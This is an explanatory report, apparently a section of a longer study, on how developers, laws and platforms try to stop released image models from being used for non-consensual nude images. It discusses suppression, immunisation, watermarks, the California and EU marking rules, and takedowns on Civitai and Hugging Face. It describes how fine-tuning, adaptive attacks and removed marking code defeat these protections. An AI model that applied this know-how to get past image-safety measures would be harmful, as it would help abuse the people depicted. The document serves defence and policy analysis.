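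Developers also have to decide how to measure success, because the same model can look nearly clean or badly protected depending on the detector and the number of tries per prompt. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tests a suppression method called DICE on newer models that need only a few denoising passes. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, one nudity detector flagged 3.2% of the pictures after suppression, while another flagged 43%. Allowing five tries per prompt raised the figures to 12.3% and 75%. The 77–98% reduction in vulnerabilities that Black Forest Labs reported for FLUX.2 also came from fine-tuning for suppression.

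### Suppression after harmless training

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its protections, but they may do so by accident. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Unified Concept Editing (UCE) to suppress unsafe content in two models. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. People judged the pictures each version made from 50 risky prompts covering nudity, violence and hate.

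The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 10 unsafe pictures, and the suppressed version made 2. After the suppressed version learned a new style through a LoRA, it made 11. After two other kinds of fine-tuning, it made 5 and 8 respectively. FLUX.1 [schnell], a newer model, made 11 before suppression, 3 after suppression, and 7 after fine-tuning.

These numbers are small, and the rise from 3 to 7 could be chance. Stable Diffusion's safety filter also complicates the count, because it blacked out 7 of the suppressed model's pictures but only 4 after the LoRA training. Some of the 11 may therefore be pictures that the filter would have hidden before. Filtering can't explain the FLUX result, since no FLUX picture was blacked out.

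He and colleagues also followed one example during training and found that the protection had visibly failed by step 800, just as the new style became prominent. They suggest that the same parts of a network may help represent several unrelated things, so strengthening those parts to learn a drawing style could also bring back nudity.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, ran a much broader test. They took 11 protection methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each protected model on harmless data, and used automatic classifiers to measure how harmful its pictures were before and after. Their robustness score is

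R = 1 / (1 + exp(d)),

where d is the harmfulness after the training minus the harmfulness before. If nothing changes, d is 0 and R is 0.5. A lower score means that the model became less safe, and a higher one that it became safer.

Alam and colleagues report more mixed scores than their description of frequent breakdowns suggests. After full fine-tuning on general pictures and captions, 4 of the 11 models scored below 0.5. With captions in other languages, 6 did on average, while only 2 did with artistic and medical pictures. The researchers tried fewer methods on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, but the results followed a similar pattern. On Stable Diffusion 3, for example, ESD scored 0.559 after general training and 0.300 after training in other languages.

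The formula also makes small changes look large. One of the weakest methods, AdvUnlearn, scored 0.159 after general training. If d uses the same 0-to-100 scale as harmfulness in the paper's safety score, that score corresponds to a rise of only about 1.7 points. The changes were larger with prompts designed to get past protections, but even the lowest score with those prompts, 0.011, corresponds to a rise of about 4.5 points.

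The benchmark combines robustness (R) with scores for safety before the extra training (S), how well pictures match harmless prompts (P), and picture quality (Q). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R), so one low score pulls it down sharply. EraseDiff, for example, has a safety score of 0.988 but an overall score of 0.166, because its quality score is 0.050. The best method, RECE, scored 0.956 overall after general training.

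The two studies disagree about UCE. It was among the most robust methods in SPQR, scoring 0.942 after full fine-tuning and 0.819 after LoRA training, but He and colleagues found that its effect disappeared after LoRA training. The studies used different training pictures, prompts and judges, and 50 prompts is a small sample. A developer who wants to know whether suppression lasts therefore has to test it with several kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, including training in other languages.

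### Immunisation against later training

Immunisation is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune on one subject while leaving it easy to fine-tune on others. The developer simulates later attempts to fine-tune the model on that subject and trains the model to resist them.

Zheng and Yeh's *IMMA* (2023) did this for image models with a two-level objective. Let θ be the weights the developer will release, and φ the changes somebody later makes to them, such as a LoRA. L(θ, φ) is the ordinary training loss on pictures of the forbidden subject, which is the average squared difference between the noise the model predicts and the noise actually added. A low loss means the model has learned the subject.

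Inner level: φ′(θ) = the φ that makes L(θ, φ) as small as possible

Outer level: choose the θ that makes L(θ, φ′(θ)) as large as possible

The inner level simulates someone fine-tuning the model as well as they can. The outer level adjusts the weights so that even the best attempt goes badly. A developer can't run a complete fine-tuning attempt for every small adjustment, so in practice the program alternates between some steps of simulated fine-tuning and some steps of adjusting the weights to resist it.

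Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA resisted harmful training but damaged the model's ability to make and learn harmless pictures. Their own method, GIFT, also has two levels but uses them differently. The inner level trains the model on safe pictures, to preserve its ordinary abilities. The outer level reduces this quantity:

−L + β × N

Here L is the loss on the forbidden pictures, and the minus sign means training increases it. N measures how far the signals inside the network differ from random noise when the model processes such pictures, and β sets how much N counts. Abdalla and colleagues include N because a model can lose the ability to draw something while its inner layers still carry information about it that later training could use to restore the ability.

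Tests of GIFT used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, 10 artistic styles and a set of pornographic pictures. GIFT kept Van Gogh's style from returning for about 600 training steps, compared with fewer than 100 for ESD. After that, the model copied individual training pictures but didn't apply the style to new subjects. In the test on sexual content, which checked results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of harmful training, the model still produced noisy or failed pictures at the last check. It could still learn harmless subjects.

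The protection lasted for all 2,500 steps of the test, which is a good result, but if a step takes one second, that is only 42 minutes. The sexual content set had 40 pictures, split between the defence and the attack, while a real community can collect many thousands. GIFT also needs representative examples of what it should block, which a developer can't lawfully collect for CSAM, and the researchers tested it on only one concept at a time.

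### Slower learning

Later researchers describe immunisation as a way to slow training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses the condition number, which describes the shape of the loss. If you imagine training as a walk down the surface of the loss, a condition number of 1 means a round bowl, and a high one means a long, narrow valley where progress along the floor is slow.

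In the simplest case, a bowl-shaped loss with the best fixed step size, each step can multiply the remaining distance by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ (kappa) is the condition number. Covering 99% of the distance then takes 23 steps if κ is 10 and about 2,300 if it is 1,000. The developer wants a high κ for the harmful subject and a low one for everything else.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) points out that a narrow valley isn't enough, because it can still have steep sides where the released model starts, so the harmful loss may fall quickly at first. The paper's method, BECON, also tries to put the model on a plateau, with little slope in any harmful direction. The paper also assumes a realistic opponent who chooses the training settings and has a budget for training.

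Such opponents are a serious problem for the existing methods. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested four of these methods, including IMMA but not GIFT, on image generators and image classifiers. The generator tests used artists' styles as the forbidden subject and measured protection as the percentage by which immunisation reduced the model's success at learning the style.

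When the attacker was the kind the developer had simulated, IMMA reduced the attacker's success by 18–24%, depending on the artist. When the researchers changed how the attacker worked, the protection weakened for every artist and, in the worst case, disappeared. Preparing for some of these changes didn't restore it.

A developer that tests an immunised model only against the simulated attacker used to train it will see a strong result but learn little about what happens after release. GIFT may do better because it doesn't imitate a particular kind of fine-tuning, and it resisted both LoRA and DreamBooth. But Abdalla and colleagues designed both the defence and those attacks.

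### Protecting uploaded photographs

Suppressing nudity or making it hard to learn doesn't prevent other edits to a real person's photograph. Some researchers have therefore tried to protect the photographs themselves. Software makes small changes to a picture before its owner posts it, and these changes interfere with attempts to edit it using an image model. But people who can retrain the model can make it work despite the changes.

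Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, put part of this protection in the model. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reconstruct a harsh pattern instead of the original picture when given a picture treated with a protection tool called Mist. To make this behaviour last, they then used a two-level objective whose inner level imitates someone retraining the model to reconstruct treated pictures normally.

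Most such defences simulate only the first few steps of an attack. Kang and colleagues also simulated a longer attack. Their protection still worked when the test ended after 20 epochs, or passes through the attacker's training pictures, whereas without the longer simulation it was gone after one. Their score, which measures how far edits of the treated picture differ from edits of the original, fell from 0.743 to 0.622, compared with 0.225 for an unprotected model.

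The method gives ordinary users worse pictures. The fidelity of untreated pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, so the average squared error in the reconstructed picture more than tripled. The result also varied between runs, and a second run kept a score of only 0.495. The test pictures were paintings, so the method may not work as well on photographs of people. It also can't help someone whose untreated photographs are already online.

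Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". They warn that people who trust an overstated guarantee are worse off than people who know the protection is fragile.

### Why cost is the right measure

No protection in the weights can make abuse impossible, because anyone who has the file can change any number in it. They can even discard the weights and train a new model. The developer can only affect how much time, money and skill an abuser needs.

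Creţu and colleagues express this as a condition for calling a model secure against a particular attacker:

T₁ + T₂ × Q ≥ T

T₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, T₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of requests needed to reach a chosen probability of success. T is a period the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years. On a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, T₁ is zero and the developer tries to make Q very large. On a released model, the developer has to raise T₁, ideally until adapting the model takes as much effort as training one from scratch. Adapting a model currently takes less than an hour in most cases.

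An abuser will take the quickest route, so slowing any other route achieves nothing. Suppose a picture takes 9 seconds to generate and a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time. A person needs 299 requests for a 95% chance of success, which takes about 45 minutes. If better suppression lowers the rate to 0.1%, they need 2,995 requests, which take about seven and a half hours. But if an hour of fine-tuning makes half of all requests succeed, they will fine-tune the model instead. The better suppression then delays them by only about 16 minutes, though a developer that tests only prompts would report a tenfold improvement.

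Immunisation would change this if it raised the fine-tuning time to 40 hours, because requests would then be the fastest route, at seven and a half hours. The two kinds of protection are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

Even 40 hours may not be much, because only one person has to spend them. If that person shares the result as a LoRA and 10,000 people download it, the work comes to about 14 seconds per person. Tamper resistance therefore helps most when such files are hard to find, which depends on the platforms that distribute them. People who adapt a model also have to collect suitable pictures, some of which may be illegal to possess, and many people who would misuse an app would never go to that trouble.

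### "The cat is out of the bag"

Anyone can already download models without these protections. If an old model is the easiest one to abuse, protecting a new model doesn't make abuse any harder, but it does make the new model worse for honest users. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

The history of Stable Diffusion partly supports it. People who wanted sexual pictures did not have to break version 2's filtering, because version 1 was still available and SDXL came out eight months later. The Civitai figures give no evidence that the total amount of this material fell.

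But current released models make far better pictures than the old ones, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, now ranks near the bottom for quality. If new models are well protected, an abuser has to accept worse pictures or do more work, whereas each poorly protected release improves what an abuser can make with no extra effort. For example, people adapted SDXL for sexual content more often, relative to its popularity, than either earlier version. Had Stability AI filtered SDXL's training data as it did for version 2, people making sexual content would probably have had to keep using version 1.5 for longer.

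Kamachee and colleagues reply mainly with an argument from harm reduction, which means making harm rarer or less severe when it can't be prevented entirely. They argue that small obstacles stop many people who are only mildly motivated. They cite research on online piracy, where removing links to pirated copies raised legal sales by 11–14% even though determined people could still find the copies. The comparison is imperfect, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. The piracy research does show, though, that people often give up on something they could still do.

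The number of developers that matter is also fairly small. In Kamachee and colleagues' counts, two video model families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, made up more than 85% of the results for sexual content on the Reddit forums. If the developers of the few most capable released models protected them well, abusers would have to rely on models that fall further behind every year. One developer acting alone achieves much less, because its users can switch to a competitor's unprotected model.

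The objection is therefore strongest against protections that greatly impair ordinary use. Kang and colleagues' method makes pictures worse for everyone, including people who never asked for protection, so only a large benefit would justify it. Filtering explicit pictures out of the training data affects most users less, though it disappoints adults who want a model for consensual erotic work. It also has to happen before training, so a developer that waits until afterward to see what its competitors do can't apply it to that model.

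## Can a released model be made to label its images?

A developer can train a model to put an invisible mark on every picture it makes, but a short, harmless round of fine-tuning can undo this training. The marks that last longest appear only when someone adds a secret phrase to the prompt, so they can identify a model but don't label its ordinary pictures.

A mark can help people find out later that an image came from AI, and sometimes which model or account it came from, but it can't stop anyone from making the image. It may help someone depicted in a fake nude prove that the picture is fake or find the person who made it. It does little about the humiliation, because people share such pictures even when they know the pictures are fake.

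### Three kinds of mark

**Signed metadata** is a statement stored in the image file. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The program that makes the picture records details such as its own name and the date, adds a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs everything with a secret key. Anyone can check whether the statement and the picture still match. However, a screenshot copies only the picture, and many websites remove metadata from uploads. A developer also can't put its secret key in a public download, because anyone could then sign in its name. People who run a released model can therefore sign only with their own keys.

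**A watermark added after generation** changes the picture slightly, in a pattern that a detector can read but people can't see. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, call this the industry's method of choice because it works with any model. They also say that it offers released models "weak to no security", since anyone running the model can skip the marking step. The same is true of watermarks placed in the noise from which generation starts, because the program that runs the model supplies that noise.

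**A watermark trained into the weights** needs no separate marking step. Stable Signature (2023) put one in the decoder, which produces the full-size picture. *GaussMarker* (2025) explains that Stable Signature's developers first trained a detector to read hidden signatures, then fine-tuned the decoder until all its pictures contained the same signature. AquaLoRA (2024) put the watermark in the denoiser instead.

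Rebuffi and colleagues' method can mark either part. They first train a network W that adds a message to the grid:

z′ = z + ε × W(z, m)

Here z is the finished grid, m is the message, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the mark. They then fine-tune the generator to produce z′ where it would have produced z, so it no longer needs W. After various edits to the pictures, the detector read 94.8% of the message's bits correctly, compared with 95.2% when W added the mark separately and 50% for guessing. The tests used models that generate pictures from fixed categories, not from written prompts.

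A message trained into a model is the same in every copy of the model file, so it can show which model made a picture but not who ran it. A host can give each picture its own number and look that number up in its logs to find who requested the picture. A developer that shares weights with a few partners could mark each partner's copy differently, which would show whose copy had leaked.

### Which marks last?

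A detector needs a threshold for how many bits must match. If the bits decoded from unmarked images are random, fewer than one in a million of those images will match a 48-bit message in 41 or more bits.

In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the one-in-a-million standard to test several marks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned the marked models on about 1,200 *Naruto*-style pictures, the same kind of harmless training that brought back suppressed content in He and colleagues' study. AquaLoRA's mark was almost undetectable after 200 steps of fine-tuning.

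Wang and colleagues' own method, SleeperMark, trains the denoiser to hide a message in the picture when a prompt begins with a secret phrase, and to behave like the original model otherwise. This trains the model to keep the mark separate from the subjects and styles it draws, so teaching it a new style disturbs the mark much less.

| Kind of mark | In a released model | After fine-tuning | After ordinary edits to the picture |
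|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Optional | Unaffected if the program still adds it | Often lost |
| Watermark added after generation | Optional | Unaffected if the program still adds it | Detected in 49% to 99.9% of pictures, depending on the method |
| In the decoder (Stable Signature) | Built in | Survives changes to the denoiser, but not to the decoder | Detected in 72% |
| In the denoiser, in every picture (AquaLoRA) | Built in | Detected in 0.1% or fewer after 200 steps of LoRA training | Detected in 95% |
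| In the denoiser, with a secret phrase (SleeperMark) | Built in | Detected in 98–99% after 2,000 steps of LoRA training | Detected in 98% |

The range for added watermarks, from Lee and Cho's *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026), allows a 1% false-alarm rate, so it can't be compared directly with the last three rows. In the same comparison, results for marks in the starting noise also varied widely, from 70% for Tree-Ring to 100% for Gaussian Shading, so whether a mark survives editing depends more on its design than on when the program adds it. Gaussian Shading was still detectable in at least 98% of pictures after another image model had edited them.

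SleeperMark's results are impressive, although detection fell to 93% after 1,000 steps of DreamBooth training, which changes all the denoiser's weights. The method lets a developer recognise its own model, but it doesn't label the images that ordinary users make. If the developer suspects that an app runs on a modified copy, it can enter the secret phrase and read the message in the resulting picture, without seeing the app's weights. It can't test a copy on somebody's home computer this way.

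Later work has not yet produced a lasting label for released models. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) still described existing schemes as vulnerable to fine-tuning and proposed another way to protect a model's ownership mark. *Cert-LAS* (2026) also concerns ownership, and shows that a marked model can still learn new subjects and styles. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (November 2026) ties the mark to special words in the prompt. Lee and Cho only conjecture about how retraining affects marks, and leave the testing to others.

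*AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the mark into a LoRA, so that every picture made with that add-on carries it. This could help an artist trace the use of a LoRA in her own style, but someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people has no reason to mark it.

### California's rule on removed marks

The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires developers to put a hidden record of origin in the images their systems make. Under the Act's first version, a developer that licensed its system had to require licensees to keep the marking ability. The developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled that ability (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

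That rule lasted about eight weeks, until an amendment, SB 1000, replaced it on September 30 with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California.

Under the new text, published by CalMatters (2026), a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies must end the licensee's permission or send a notice within 72 hours. A licensee who receives a notice must restore the marking or stop using and sharing the system, and must tell the developer within 96 hours which option it has chosen. If the licensee doesn't report back or refuses to comply, the developer must report this to the state's Attorney General. Violations cost $5,000 each.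 The Act does not require developers to monitor what licensees do.

The option of sending a notice solves a problem for developers that use open-source licences. Apache 2.0, the licence for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, grants a copyright permission that is irrevocable under its terms, so a developer could hardly promise to revoke it.

The Act is harder to reconcile with a mark in the weights. The hidden record must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A fixed message could link to a web page with the names and version, but it can't contain the date of an image made later. The program that runs the model has to add that information, and whoever downloads the model controls that program. The record must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". All these requirements apply only as far as technically feasible,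 so the developer of a released model could argue that it can do no more.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also erase a model's mark. For example, an illustrator who trains a model on her own drawings may remove the mark without noticing. If that mark was how the model complied with the Act, she has modified the model in the way the notice rule describes, even though she meant no harm.

### The European duty

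Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and a grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the duty to mark generated images. That duty falls on the provider of a *system*, and under the Act's introductory recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could therefore argue that the company building an app has to do the marking. That argument is weaker if the developer also supplies a ready-to-run program. The recitals do mention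 marking at the model level as a way to help companies that build on the model.

In June the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026). The Office of Senator Josh Becker (2026), who wrote California's law, quotes the chairs of the group that worked on the code's marking rules as saying that these rules are aligned with that law. Unlike California's law, Article 50(2) itself has no rule on licensees who remove the marking.

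### When a user removes the marking code

Suppose a developer releases a model in California with a program that marks each finished picture. Clara downloads both, removes the marking code, and makes sexual images of a colleague on her own computer.

At this point only Clara knows. The developer can't see her requests and has no duty to look. If one of the pictures appears online, no mark links it to the model. A mark in the weights might still identify the model, but not Clara, because every downloaded copy has the same mark.

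A missing mark could make an image more convincing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes Becker's concern that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. SB 1000 dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, but people used to checking for hidden marks could also wrongly assume that unmarked images are authentic.

Suppose Clara also uploads her modified version to a model-sharing site under her own name, and someone tells the developer. The developer then knows about the change and can identify her, so it has 72 hours to act.

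Sending Clara a notice is a stronger step than ending her licence. Her copy of the model will still work without a licence, and the amended Act requires her to stop because of a notice, not because her licence has ended. The developer would have to enforce the licence itself, which may not be possible. After a notice, Clara has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop, so her deadline falls no more than a week after the developer's discovery. If she does neither, the developer has to report her, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Because the Act no longer has a user threshold, Clara may also count as a developer once she has published her version, and would then have her own duty to mark its pictures.

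Neither step deletes copies that others have already downloaded from the site. The site will have its own duties from January 2027 under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025).

The Act's marking rules also don't depend on what a picture shows. If Clara had left the marking code in place, she could have made the same images without breaking those rules, although other laws may forbid the images.

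The rule is much more useful against a company that removes the marking from a photo-editing app. The model's developer can make a few pictures with the app, see that the marking is missing, and send a notice to the company's address. The company would probably restore the marking rather than lose the model its product runs on. If the company also keeps logs, it could then use the identifier in a reported fake nude to find the account that made the image.

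## Can the sites that distribute and run released models enforce the rules?

A site that stores model files can remove them and ban their uploaders. A site that also runs the models regains most of a host's powers, including refusing requests. The largest sites do both, but they have used these powers unevenly. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, after losing its card processor. A year later, almost none of the popular image tools that researchers examined on Hugging Face had a filter.

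### The chain from developer to user

| Who | What passes through their hands | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights | The release itself, but little afterwards |
| Distribution platform | Model files, descriptions and example pictures | Downloads from its site and uploads from a banned account |
| Modifier | Training pictures and the resulting model or LoRA | Only their own uploads |
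| App operator | Customers' prompts, photographs and finished pictures | Any request to that app |
| User | The finished picture | Only their own use |

In *Open source AI project*, published by the French data protection authority, Berkouk and Charles (2025) credit adapting and resharing models with some of AI's greatest successes. They also warn that it is becoming hard to trace where models and data came from.

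Many people modify models, build apps with them or use them, but most look for models on only a few platforms. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. Removing a popular file from one of these platforms therefore affects far more people than a developer could track down individually. But a platform can't do anything about files that people trade privately.

### Models made to depict real people

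*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the largest count of such files: 34,439 models on Civitai that the uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs, and many uploaders said they had needed as few as 20 pictures to train a model. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

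Hawkins and colleagues then checked 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were made to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face 197, so in late 2024 Civitai alone could have removed about nine-tenths of the models of real people in this sample.

A few accounts also did much of the uploading. One uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each. Banning the busiest uploaders would therefore have slowed the supply considerably, at least until they opened new accounts.

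The count doesn't show how many models people used for sexual images, because the researchers generated no pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

Civitai's rule covered only the pictures displayed on the site, so a model with modest example pictures could stay online whatever it could produce. This large gap is hard to close by inspecting files, because users can combine a LoRA trained entirely on ordinary portraits of a person with a model trained on pornography to make pornographic images of that person.

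Civitai enforced its rule on children more effectively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. The researchers conclude that takedowns can work when a platform actively looks for violations.

### Storing a model and running it

A site that only stores a model never receives the prompts people type or the pictures they make, but one that also runs the model has the same controls over its users as any other host.

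Civitai has an image generator on its own site. It began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. In a test described in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the filter worked for some celebrities, but the generator still made sexual images of others. OctoML, which supplied the computing power, stopped doing business with Civitai.

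A later policy change shows how a developer can benefit from a platform's control over the generator. Stability AI banned sexually explicit content in its acceptable use policy from July 31, 2025. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site removed Stability AI's core models from its generator the day before, to stay compliant. Stability AI's terms had an immediate effect because an identifiable company was running the models.

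Hugging Face runs models through Spaces, which are small apps that anyone can write and others can use in a browser, often for free. Hugging Face provides the servers, but the author writes the code, so a Space has a filter only if its author adds one or Hugging Face requires it.

### What researchers found on Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined Spaces for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. Their study, published in July, had three parts.

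They first looked for safety checks in the source code. On June 25 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Most of the output checks used the old safety filter from Stable Diffusion. According to a letter from a US senator, there were nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 had a filter.

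A review of a Space's code can't detect protections in the model's weights or a filter on another company's server that the Space relies on. The researchers therefore tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces, giving each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a single, undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests.

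Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, and the researchers chose them by rank rather than at random. But these models power the tools a visitor finds first, and most of them complied with plain requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on the site for a week to find out what people ask for. They did not advertise them for sexual content. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of generating an image. The researchers logged no account names or internet addresses. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages.

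Google's Gemma 4, a model that can interpret text and pictures, sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The last two columns of the table show the researchers' percentages converted to a common base.

| Kind of request | Reported share | Share of all requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 73% | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 61% | 655 |
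| Sexual and concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 4.9% | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users tried to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests concerned someone recognisable, such as a celebrity. The rest seemed to concern ordinary people, but the researchers could not tell how many of them were real and how many were AI-generated. The 655 requests are therefore not all attempts to make NCII.

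Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note from August 2026, gives a different figure for children, "up to 4.5%". The figures differ mainly because the note counts them as a share of all requests, while the July report counts them as a share of sexual requests. As a share of all requests, the July figure is 4.9%, or about 53 requests, compared with about 49 in the note. Neither document explains the difference of about four requests.

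The number is also uncertain because software did most of the classification. If Gemma wrongly labelled 1% of the other sexual requests as concerning a minor, about seven of the 53 would be mistakes. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that both automated and manual classification can produce errors, and they did not study private or restricted-access Spaces.

They call 73% a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, because they had not marketed theirs for sexual use. That may be right, but the experiment could also have inflated the share. Every request failed, so a person might have tried several wordings, and without account data nobody can tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. People who only want to remove a background can also use ChatGPT or a phone app, while people whom those services refuse have more reason to try a Space. The result describes demand for unfiltered editing tools,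 not for image editors in general.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It can enforce these rules. Hugging Face disabled access to one undressing tool because the tool broke its content policy, according to the company's notice on the tool's page.

In reply to the study, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. The reply appears in a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), which cites reporting by *WIRED*.

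Hassan asked what the company had tried and why it had not worked. She also asked how many Spaces it had removed, what review a Space went through before it became public, and how a person depicted in a fake nude could report the tool that made it. She wanted answers by August 20. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

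Hugging Face doesn't have to filter every request to find out which tools will undress people. It is right that filtering every request would be difficult, because someone who builds a Space can write almost any program, and the company may not know which part of it handles the prompt or the finished picture.

### Testing the tools automatically

Bouchaud and Faddoul built a system that tests Spaces from the outside. It examines the picture a Space returns and checks two things:

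1. **Is it the same person?** A face-recognition model compares the face in the output with the face in the input. If their similarity is above a chosen threshold, the system treats them as the same person.
2. **Is the output sexual?** A second model looks for exposed body parts or judges the picture as a whole.

A Space fails if the answer to both questions is yes. Checking only for nudity would also flag tools that draw invented adults, which may be lawful, and checking only the face would flag every ordinary photo editor.

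The system can operate many Spaces automatically because they use Gradio, a toolkit that gives nearly every app a standard interface for other programs. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83% used Gradio. In August the system found multiple Spaces that could undress people in images.

The cost should be modest, because the platform tests each tool occasionally and doesn't have to check every picture its users make. Suppose it tests 10,000 Spaces with five requests each, and each picture takes 10 seconds. That comes to about 139 hours of computing, or less than six days on one graphics card. (These numbers are illustrative. The researchers' system may be faster or slower.)

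Measuring the system's accuracy would require knowing how many bad tools it missed and how many tools it wrongly flagged, not just that it found some bad ones. Repeating the test would reduce the misses. A single test will usually miss a Space that complies with 30% of requests, but five independent tests have an 83% chance of catching it at least once.

The system would still make other mistakes. Bouchaud and Faddoul point out that the face threshold is arbitrary and that nudity detectors miss some degrading edits that leave the person dressed. The system also can't catch a tool that makes sexual images of a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no uploaded face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition, although about 96% of the abusive requests in their experiment concerned people who were not public figures.

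Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do about a Space that fails. It could disable tools built for undressing people and give the author of a general photo editor a deadline to add a filter.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Financial pressure led to Civitai's ban. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on May 23, 2025. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, which the company said was required to continue talks with new payment partners. The company also cited the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images signed that week, and the EU's AI Act.

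The new rule closed the gap that Hawkins and colleagues had described. It covered any likeness of a real person, even if the example pictures were innocent, so moderators no longer had to guess what a LoRA was for. It even covered drawings of film characters that resembled the actors who played them.

Payment firms had so much influence because Civitai's whole business depended on their services. The models of real people earned very little directly, with total tips of almost 1.5 million Buzz, or about $1,500, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Two months later, Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

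This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a rule about consent. Tensor.Art's restrictions covered pornography in general, including images of people who don't exist. Earlier, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had described how the payment company Stripe refused to serve the adult industry, including adults who consented to their work, while processing payments for Civitai, where people shared models of women without their consent. Payment firms also have less influence over free tools, like many of those on Hugging Face.

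### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich gave to 404 Media. That total is consistent with the earlier count of 34,439, since users were adding about 2,400 a month by the end of 2024.

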